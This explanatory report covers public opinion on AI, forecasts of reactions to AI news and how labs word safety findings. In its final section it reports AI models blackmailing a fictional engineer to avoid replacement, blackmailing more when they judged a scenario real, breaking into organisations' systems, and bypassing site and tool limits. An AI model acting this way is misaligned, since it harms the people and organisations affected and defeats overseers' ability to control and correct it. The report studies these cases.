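Other people's bad experiences with AI also shape public opinion. In 2024, screenshots of AI answers recommending glue on pizza and one small rock a day spread widely, as did the claim that "strawberry" has two Rs. Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that people who typed in these questions wanted a silly answer to laugh at and share, and would have been disappointed if the company had already fixed it. Screenshots of a failure can therefore keep circulating after the fault is fixed, because they are still funny and a correct answer from a current model is not worth posting.

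Sarkar's argument is also a reason not to treat sharing these jokes as evidence that a person thinks current AI is stupid. Everyone who shares the rock answer knows it is wrong, and part of the fun is imagining someone naive enough to follow it. The paper is an essay based on examples from late 2024, so it doesn't measure how often its explanation applies.

### What people expect from future AI

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a large survey from October 2026, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. This suggests that many people expect a lot from AI, which would be surprising if stale claims had left the public with too low an opinion of it.

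Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if investors, customers and governments expect AI to become very powerful. It also benefits if people attribute doubts about AI to a lack of experience with it, which is close to the survey's conclusion. The staff also have a stake in the company's success, though Anthropic points out that their answers are not its official forecast.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from its online panel between 11 and 23 August. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments in the same month. Both groups estimated the date by which AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents were asked what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone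 used AI for the task.

Anthropic's employees and other Americans gave similar answers about what AI can do today but very different ones about 2030. This is some evidence against the theory that outdated information explains why the public differs from insiders. Anthropic's employees work with new models every day, so if other Americans were relying on old facts, the groups should disagree most about the present.

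The theory could still be partly right. Similar averages can hide errors that cancel out, with some people overrating current AI and others underrating it. Between 12% and 21% of public respondents also answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of each result. If the least informed were the most likely to choose "don't know", this made the public look better informed than it is. The employees had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions.

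The exclusions affect the 39% as well. If 12% to 21% of the adults gave no opinion on the Nobel question, those who expected such a discovery by 2030 were between 31% and 34% of everyone asked:

0.39 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.34, and 0.39 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.31

About a third of American adults is still a lot of people for such an ambitious prediction. The sample is also limited because people choose to join the panel and adults who don't use the internet can't take part. Weighting by age, income and education may not correct for that.

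The gap was even larger for questions about people's own jobs. Employed adults expected on average that AI could do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Only 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job, compared with more than half of the staff.

Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work predicted higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups share a view of how the labour market works but have had different experiences of AI. In support, 59% of employees said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work.

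Anthropic's staff may expect more from AI because of their experience with it, but people who already expected a great deal from AI are also more likely to apply for a job there. The staff also do different work from most Americans, much of it the kind in which Karpathy sees the fastest progress. To test whether experience explains the expectations, researchers could give a random group of ordinary workers the same tools and survey them again some months later.

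Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy to calculate the growth they implied. The median for 2030 was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for employees, and beliefs about time saved explained more of the difference than any other factor. Most respondents probably didn't have a growth rate in mind, and the result depends on the company's model. But even the public's more cautious answers imply a boom, since 5.4% would be about twice the growth Americans are used to.

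Expectations can also change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, though the implied growth rate had hardly changed. Anthropic already had a newer figure when it published the 39% in October.

### Concern about jobs, trust and meaning

Americans feel worse about AI than these expectations alone would suggest. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more jobs.

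Other pollsters get similar results from different questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade and 42% a negative one. In Pew's February survey, which asked about society over 20 years, the figures were 16% and 40%.

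Much of this concern, especially about jobs, would remain if people had up-to-date information. A person who learns that AI now solves research-level maths problems has more reason to worry about work than someone who still believes the 5% figure. Anthropic's earlier and much larger poll, which YouGov ran with 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, is consistent with this. The Decoder reported that 64% feared job losses and that this fear grew with education. If ignorance of AI were behind the fear, one would expect it to fall with education, unless general education is a poor guide to what people know about AI.

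Distrust doesn't depend on test scores either. Pew found that 59% of adults have little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% have little or none in the government to regulate it. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America covered in June, 69% trusted AI companies only a little or not at all. Updating people on the companies' promises could easily increase their distrust, since Anthropic and Google have both loosened well-known commitments.

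People also worry about how AI will affect their lives. When Rainie and Anderson asked Americans to choose between two statements, 64% chose the one predicting that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing humans in most tasks, while 36% thought that freedom from routine work would help people find greater purpose. Some 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. These fears could grow with accurate information, because a stronger model would make it more plausible that AI will replace humans in "most tasks".

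Bad experiences with chatbots don't seem to be the main source of concern. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users see a benefit. Rainie and Anderson similarly found that people were generally positive about their own use but worried about the effect on everyone.

Whether people use AI does not seem to determine how they feel about it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In June, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. People over 65, who use chatbots much less, were at least as concerned, at 59%.

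### Would current facts change these attitudes?

Some stale claims raise concern about AI and others lower it, so correcting all of them at once could move concern either way. The table gives the likely effect of four corrections, inferred from what each claim implies. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Outdated or mistaken belief | How it probably affects people | Likely effect of a correction |
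|---|---|---|
| AI cannot solve hard maths problems | Less worry about jobs, less respect for the technology | Higher expectations and more worry about jobs |
| One prompt uses a bottle of water | More concern about the environment | Less concern about personal use, though local disputes remain |
| Anthropic will pause training if its safety measures fall behind | Reassurance | Less trust in the company |
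| The EU's high-risk rules already apply | Reassurance in Europe | More demand for enforcement |

Only the claim about the bottle of water clearly makes people more worried about AI than the facts warrant. The other three probably make them less worried. So anyone who thinks Americans dislike AI because their information is out of date has to show that claims like the water figure outweigh all the others.

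The Future of Life Institute's poll offers some evidence that people who know more about current AI capabilities are more concerned about AI. Among people who scored high on the test of current capabilities, 79% saw possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of moderate scorers and 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also keener on some benefits. For example, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

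Suppose for a moment that knowledge caused these differences. The three groups make up 24%, 61% and 15% of the sample, which gives

0.24 × 79 + 0.61 × 65 + 0.15 × 48 ≈ 66%

and matches the overall result in the poll. If everybody learned enough to score high and then answered like the high scorers, the share would rise from 66% to 79%. Better knowledge would make the public 13 points more worried about extinction.

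There are good reasons to doubt that knowledge caused these differences. The test rewards people for knowing that AI can deceive and can resist being shut down, so anyone who already finds AI alarming has an advantage. High scorers were also older, richer and more often college graduates. Low scorers agreed less with nearly every statement, about benefits as well as risks, which may only mean that they had thought less about the subject. The group that paid for the poll also campaigns on AI risk, so it had an interest in finding that informed people worry more about it.

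The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI or machine learning. Low scorers on the test were also among the groups most open to it, at 39%. Pew Research Center (2025) found in surveys from 2024 that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public, including about jobs. The experts had chosen to work on AI, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. Both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would be too lax.

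All of this evidence is correlational. Menon and Zhang ran an experiment on a related question, giving some people a shorter timeline for AI's development and others a longer one. Because they assigned people at random, their experiment is much better than a poll for finding causes. But it varied a forecast, so it can't show what happens when someone who believes an outdated fact learns the current one. Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they gave people up-to-date facts about AI and then measured their attitudes.

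Without one, a rough calculation can at least show how large the effect would have to be:

change in overall concern = share who hold the outdated belief × effect of correcting it

Suppose that all 28% of adults who had tried a chatbot but rarely used one hold an outdated belief that makes them more worried about AI. For that belief to explain 10 of the 52 points in Pew's result, correcting it would have to remove concern from 36% of them (0.28 × 0.36 = 0.10). The average political fact-check has an effect of d = 0.29, which would shift an evenly split group by about 11 points. A correction with that effect would lower overall concern by about 3 points. Even that may be too high, because fact-checks mostly change beliefs about particular claims, and general attitudes are probably harder to change. The effect would be larger if many more people held the belief, which is possible for the claim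 about the bottle of water.

Stale claims are more likely to matter for narrower decisions, such as whether to use a chatbot. Ren's revised estimate removes most of the reason for someone who avoids chatbots only because of the bottle of water claim. Someone who gave up on AI after a few bad answers in 2024 might start using it again after an afternoon with a current model, but still want it regulated as strictly as before.

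## Predicting how the public will react to AI news

Nobody has measured how learning an up-to-date fact changes people's attitudes to AI, so predicting their reaction to the next piece of AI news involves a lot of guesswork. Labs and governments still have to guess when they decide how to announce a new model or publish a warning. Some forecasters and pollsters have written down their guesses, so others can check them.

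People may react to AI news by paying attention to it, changing what they believe AI can do, feeling differently about AI, or wanting the government to act, and any of these can happen without the others. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 1, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In late 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, although half were more concerned than excited about AI. Worried people may not want new laws, since many of them don't trust the government to regulate AI.

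### Predicting no change

A forecast is only useful if it beats a simple rule, and the simplest is to predict no change. Pew has asked Americans six times how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table compares the no-change rule with one that predicts the last change will happen again.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Miss if predicting no change | Miss if predicting the last change again |
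|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 1 | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 14 | 13 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 1 | 15 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 2 | 3 |

The no-change rule missed by 3.8 points on average, but four of its five misses were only 1 or 2 points. Pew's margin of error for 2026 is 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, two results would have to differ by about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So opinion may not have changed in those four intervals.

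Over the four surveys that both rules can predict, assuming that the last change would repeat missed by 7.75 points on average, compared with 4.5 for assuming no change. After the jump in 2023, the first rule would have predicted 66% for 2024. Anyone who concluded in the summer of 2023 that concern was rising fast would have made the same mistake.

One jump in five intervals is weak evidence of how often jumps happen. It is consistent with a chance per interval anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

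### What caused the jump in 2023?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the first two weeks of publicity seem to have had little effect on public concern about AI. Pew's next survey began twelve days after the release and found concern only one point higher than in 2021, though the comparison is imperfect because the 2021 question included an explanation of what AI programs do. The jump in concern came at some point in the following seven months.

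Too much happened in those months to single out one cause. Many more people tried ChatGPT, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Pew's series has no survey between December and the end of July, and no comparison group of Americans who missed the news. The surveys show that the jump came after ChatGPT's release, but not how much of it was due to the product and how much to the warnings about it.

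The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by 5. Many people with mixed feelings probably became more concerned, although these totals don't show how individuals' answers changed.

Later surveys suggest that public concern doesn't simply follow what AI can do. The best models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath in late 2024 to solving half of the problems in its Tiers 1 to 3 by spring 2026, yet concern barely changed between surveys taken before and after that progress. Either most people never heard about the progress, or it didn't make them more concerned.

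### How forecasters have done

In its yearly AI forecasting survey, AI Digest asked people at the start of 2025 to predict what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The answer would be the average of Gallup's last four monthly polls, according to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. The starting figure was about 0.4%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecast as 2% and the result as 0.625%. The median forecast was off by about 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2.

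These are tiny shares. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so 0.625% is about six people.

The same forecasters were much better at predicting AI progress. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. AI Digest had recruited most of the 421 participants through X and its newsletter, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. They may have expected other people to start sharing their worries. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff, who also take these risks very seriously, did particularly well on the public opinion question. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number.

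Other forecasts also predicted that attention would grow. One estimate for the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus was 1.15% (*What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*). This was closer than AI Digest's median, but a forecast of no change would have been closer still. For January 2028, the estimate in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3% in August 2025 and had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026, still almost 19 times the 2025 result. That forecast could yet turn out right, but the share would have to rise by about 11 points in roughly two years.

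AI Digest's survey for 2026 replaced its question about public attention to AI with one about public attitudes, which may be easier to measure. The new question uses a YouGov poll, taking the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and subtracting the share who think the reverse. In a copy of Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, traders gave about an 85% chance that the second group would be larger. The last YouGov poll of the year will determine the result.

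AI experts have made few forecasts of how the public will react to AI news. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, seems to have included no questions on public opinion in its first three rounds.

### Asking a language model to answer for the public

Researchers can also ask a language model to predict how people would answer a survey. The simplest way is to describe the population and ask what percentage would choose each answer. A more elaborate way is to simulate individual respondents. Gallup, for example, interviews members of its panel in depth, creates an AI agent from each person's answers, and asks the agents new questions.

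Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Baltimore Area Survey in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. Bafna and colleagues registered its predictions before the survey began, so the model can't have memorised the real answers.

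The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking). For 14 of the 22 questions, the predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. But it predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when only 37.5% had. The simulated people also agreed with each other more than real people did. This is a particular problem for predicting reactions to news, because the simulation could show broad agreement about an announcement that splits the public.

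Pollsters have reported similar weaknesses. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In Singapore, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated people could get the average answers to many questions roughly right while combining opinions in ways no real population would.

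### How many real people a simulation is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured accuracy in a more practical unit. A simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error is as large as that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

G is the simulation's average squared error, summed over the answer options. V is the variance of one person's answer, θ(1 − θ) summed over the options, where θ is the share of people choosing each one. If opinion is split 60/40, V is 0.48, and a source as accurate as a survey of r respondents is typically off by √(0.24 / r) for each option.

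Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after every model's training had ended. Each model's predictions were as informative as the answers of between 7 and 49 respondents. The combined predictions of all 16 were only as informative as 50 respondents' answers, because the models mostly made the same errors. Agreement between several chatbots about how the public will react is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

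They also had 44 questions that one American poll had asked twice within five weeks, which allows a direct comparison with the no-change rule.

| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents | Typical error on a 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 18 | 11.5 points |
| Best model | 86 | 5.3 points |
| The earlier poll | 286 | 2.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, shown the earlier poll | 390 | 2.5 points |

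The errors in the last column follow from the formula. Repeating the earlier poll's result predicted the later poll more accurately than any model that hadn't seen that result. But the two polls were typically only 12 days apart, and opinion has more time to change over a year.

On the same scale, the previous result for Pew's question was as informative as about 900 respondents in the four quiet intervals. In the interval with the jump, V was 0.57 and G was 0.032, so the previous result was as informative as only about 18 respondents. A good model might do better than the previous result in a year like that, though nobody has shown that one would have predicted the jump.

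### Old training data and new events

A model that has learned what people thought up to its knowledge cutoff can do well when opinion is stable, since it then works much like the no-change rule. A model trained on text up to the end of 2022 could have learned that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but not what happened over the following months, as the figure rose to 52%. Researchers can describe a new event in the prompt, but the model still has to estimate what people believed just before the event.

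Published results can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that researchers often cite, and between 13 and 79 on the six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers. But the models did no worse overall on the new polls, which came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate. Many of these polls were also about politics, on which views often change slowly.

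AI-simulated respondents are less accurate on less familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns got simulated results within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but the results were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Verasight, the company behind the test, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. But Bafna and colleagues, who don't sell surveys, also found large errors on a few new questions.

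More recent information doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Bang and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.2 recent results from other pollsters, the number of survey respondents its predictions were worth rose only from 30 to 31. When they showed it people's real answers to half of the same survey, that number rose to 54.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) found in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* that models queried during the 2024 US election campaign overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 points. Web access didn't correct this. Old data can't be the whole explanation, because Harris's ratings had risen that summer, so outdated figures should have made the estimates too low. The study tested 2024 models, and the size of the error may be different in today's.

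Models may predict how much a message changes opinion better than they predict opinion itself, because an error that applies equally to people who see the message and people who don't will cancel out. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 predicted which messages would have larger effects about as well as pooled human forecasts, even for studies that were not public at its training cutoff, but it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A lab that tested two versions of an announcement on such a model could learn which would worry people more but still expect far too strong a reaction to both.

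### People who start from different beliefs

People may react to the gap between the news and what they thought AI could already do, and stale claims could change the size of that gap. This is a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. In its simplest form:

average reaction = share who see the news × average gap between the news and their earlier belief × effect of each point of that gap

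Suppose the news is that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Someone who still believes the 5% figure would see a jump of 92.6 points, while someone who knew that Claude Fable 5 had already scored 90.2% would see one of 7.4. If 70% of the audience believe the old figure and the rest know the newer one, the average jump is 67 points, about nine times what the better-informed group sees. Forecasters who follow AI closely are in that group and could easily expect little public reaction because the news didn't surprise them. This example is only an illustration, since the 70% is invented and most people have probably never heard of FrontierMath.

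A bigger gap between what people believe about AI and what it can do might not produce a bigger reaction. Someone who is sure that AI can't do maths may dismiss news of a high maths score as hype, and someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may find the same score unremarkable.

The forecasting record is also evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis that outdated beliefs make people react strongly to AI news. If they did, progress since 2024 should have startled people repeatedly, but concern hardly changed, and AI Digest's forecasters overestimated how much attention AI would get. The hypothesis could still be true if little of the news reached people with outdated beliefs. In that case, the share of people who see the news would matter more than how much it surprises them.

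Existing surveys could provide a first test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives answers to the same questions about AI from February–March and June–July 2026, broken down by how much people use AI. If people who rarely use it changed their views more after a widely covered release, that would fit the hypothesis, but it would be weak evidence. Using AI is not the same as knowing what the best models can do, and other news could have affected the groups differently.

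An experiment would be better. The closest existing one is Menon and Zhang's, which varied forecasts of AI's development. Researchers could ask people what they think the best AI can do, then randomly assign them to read a real announcement or an unrelated story. They would measure attention, beliefs, attitudes and support for regulation immediately afterwards and again a month later. A third group could read the announcement with one added line giving the previous best score, to test whether that reduces surprise. If people who had guessed that the best AI scored 5% reacted no differently from people who had guessed 90%, outdated beliefs would not help to predict reactions to this kind of news.

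## How AI labs can report safety findings that will age

Safety findings go out of date much as test scores do. A lab publishes a result from testing one model under particular conditions, and people may repeat it for years as a fact about "AI". Because labs write the first version of these claims, they have more influence than anyone else over how later readers misunderstand them.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. One passage described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model resorted to blackmail. People were still telling the story in autumn 2026, although Anthropic's newer models do not do this in the same test.

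### The blackmail test

In the test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a made-up company and could read its emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values.

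Anthropic explained in the same passage that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a longer study of 16 models from several developers. In its main version, the model also had the goal of serving American interests, which clashed with the company's plans. The researchers ran each model 100 times. The table shows how often seven of the models resorted to blackmail.

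| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

The widely cited 96% blackmail rate comes from one model, Claude Opus 4, on one prompt. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten that prompt to make harmful behaviour more likely in Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.6. When they removed both the threat and the conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, lowered Opus 4's rate to 37%.

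In another variation, the researchers told Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it called the situation real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. These two groups alone account for

0.214 × 55.1% + 0.648 × 6.5% ≈ 16%

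of all the runs. The overall rate must have been between 16% and 30%, depending on what the model did when it gave no verdict, so a short notice in the prompt was enough to bring it down from 86% or more. This is not simply good news. Since the model misbehaved more when it called the scenario real, Anthropic suggested that artificial tests may understate the problem, though it cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not show what it "believes".

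Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real use and didn't expect these scenarios to be common for the models of the time.

### What newer models do

In a May 2026 update, *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had ever resorted to blackmail on the test. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so the 96% figure stopped describing the company's newest models within months.

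A perfect score doesn't prove that a model never blackmails. If Anthropic ran each new model 100 times, as in 2025, a model with a true blackmail rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The update also covers only Claude models, while nine of the 16 models in the 2025 study came from other companies. The claim that "AI models blackmail people in tests" may therefore be out of date for Claude, but the update doesn't show whether it still holds for the others.

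### How people tell the story in 2026

In May 2026, Space Daily ran an article called *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials*. On 2 August, simpson96 (2026) reposted it on the forum Free Republic. The article names Claude Opus 4 and explains that the engineer it tried to blackmail was fictional, but the headline omits the version and wrongly says the targets were testers.

The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", but the figure refers to 96 of 100 runs of a single scenario. The article did include the newer results. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* made clear that the tests were controlled and fictional but didn't identify which Claude model Anthropic had tested.

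In October, Mark (2026) published *'BLACKMAILING HUMANS'* on an investment blog, promising "4 Real Cases of AI Blackmailing its Creators". The post consists of a video and two sentences about "recent safety tests", with no lab, model or date. The description fits the 2025 experiments, which were not real cases and were no longer recent by then.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* made the opposite mistake, reporting that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the misalignment from newer models. Anthropic had reported a perfect score on one evaluation, and acknowledged in the same post that its audits could not yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

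These examples don't show how typical such errors are, and the retellings haven't simply got worse with time. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's warning that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. A month earlier, The Decoder had named the right model in its headline but hadn't mentioned that the engineer was fictional. Each article left out a different part of the context.

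### Reassurances that expired

Reassuring findings can also become outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through sabotage as "very low but not negligible", SOFX reported. It based much of its confidence on similarities between Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who quotes the February rating as current makes Anthropic's models look safer than the company judged them to be in August.

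A count of security incidents went out of date even faster, and at least one journalist kept using it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the company's first search had missed. A month later, Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) still used the July count, reporting that Anthropic had said "last month" that its models had breached three companies.

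The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model in the February risk assessment, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A company can publish a reassurance in good faith while its own records contain evidence against it that nobody has read. The incident doesn't show that the February rating was wrong, since the rating was about catastrophes.

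### October 2026: unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

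The list of problems and Stan's headline both refer only to "Claude", without a version. According to Stan, the model that sent a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police was Claude Haiku 4.5. In a year or two, a reader could easily take the headline to be about whichever Claude they are using. Southern (2026) at least kept the setting in the headline *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, though some of the actions happened during internal use, not tests.

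Haiku 4.5 was the first in a run of Anthropic models to get a perfect score on the blackmail test. A model can pass the previous year's best-known safety test and still send the police a made-up witness statement, so a perfect score is a poor basis for any broader claim.

The phrase most likely to mislead readers later is "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic's full sentence applies it only to "the cases we've identified to date in these categories". Without those words, it would also seem to cover cases Anthropic hadn't yet found and the four break-ins, which the company considers significantly more severe. The assessment is also Anthropic's own, and outsiders can check little of it because the company withheld the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

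### December 2026: the statement on cryptography

On 5 December, at the end of a confusing week, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). On Monday Anthropic had described a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency had called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* describes how cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

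The New York Times had also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, and they defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

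Three phrases could mislead people later.

- The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". If a writer drops the word "immediate", this becomes a claim that AI doesn't threaten encryption. The companies themselves are moving their systems to new cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. The NSA had announced that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) kept the important word.
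- The weaknesses "have always existed", because they are in the underlying mathematics. Constantin (2026) put the phrase in a headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. On its own it could suggest that experts had always known about the flaws, or that nothing had changed. What changed is that someone found them.
- The findings "do not affect" the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Someone could later quote this as a general assurance that AI can't weaken those standards, although Anthropic had published its theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that same Monday. The statement explains that the two discoveries are unrelated, but a short quotation would leave that out.

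The statement doesn't name the models or the affected systems, and the companies chose not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. A complete description could help attackers here, but the companies could have added "as of 5 December 2026" and a review date to the sentence about the threat without revealing those details.

### Wording that survives quotation

The cheapest improvement is to put the model, the date and the conditions into the sentence that people are most likely to quote. VERSIO-AI, the proposed checklist for research papers, asks for similar details, but anywhere in the paper. Anthropic could have written this in 2025:

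"In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 84% of runs of a test whose fictional scenario left it no other way to avoid being replaced."

A journalist can still shorten a sentence that includes its own limits, but has to remove them on purpose. Journalists didn't need to do that with Anthropic's summary of its June 2025 study, which began by saying that "models from all developers" resorted to malicious behaviour "in at least some cases". The researchers tested 16 models, so they had better grounds for a general claim than most, but the summary's claim was easy to quote, covered AI models in general, and had no date in it.

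Anthropic dated its claim more clearly in a pilot risk report, where it argued that "our Summer 2025 frontier models" did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. A reader in 2027 will see immediately that the claim is about old models.

Dates and model names make a sentence longer and duller, and a press office may dislike them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people keep these details when they repeat a lab's claim, and the errors above give mixed evidence. The Jerusalem Post named the right model and still got the 96% wrong, so careful wording alone won't prevent every mistake.

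### Notes on old pages

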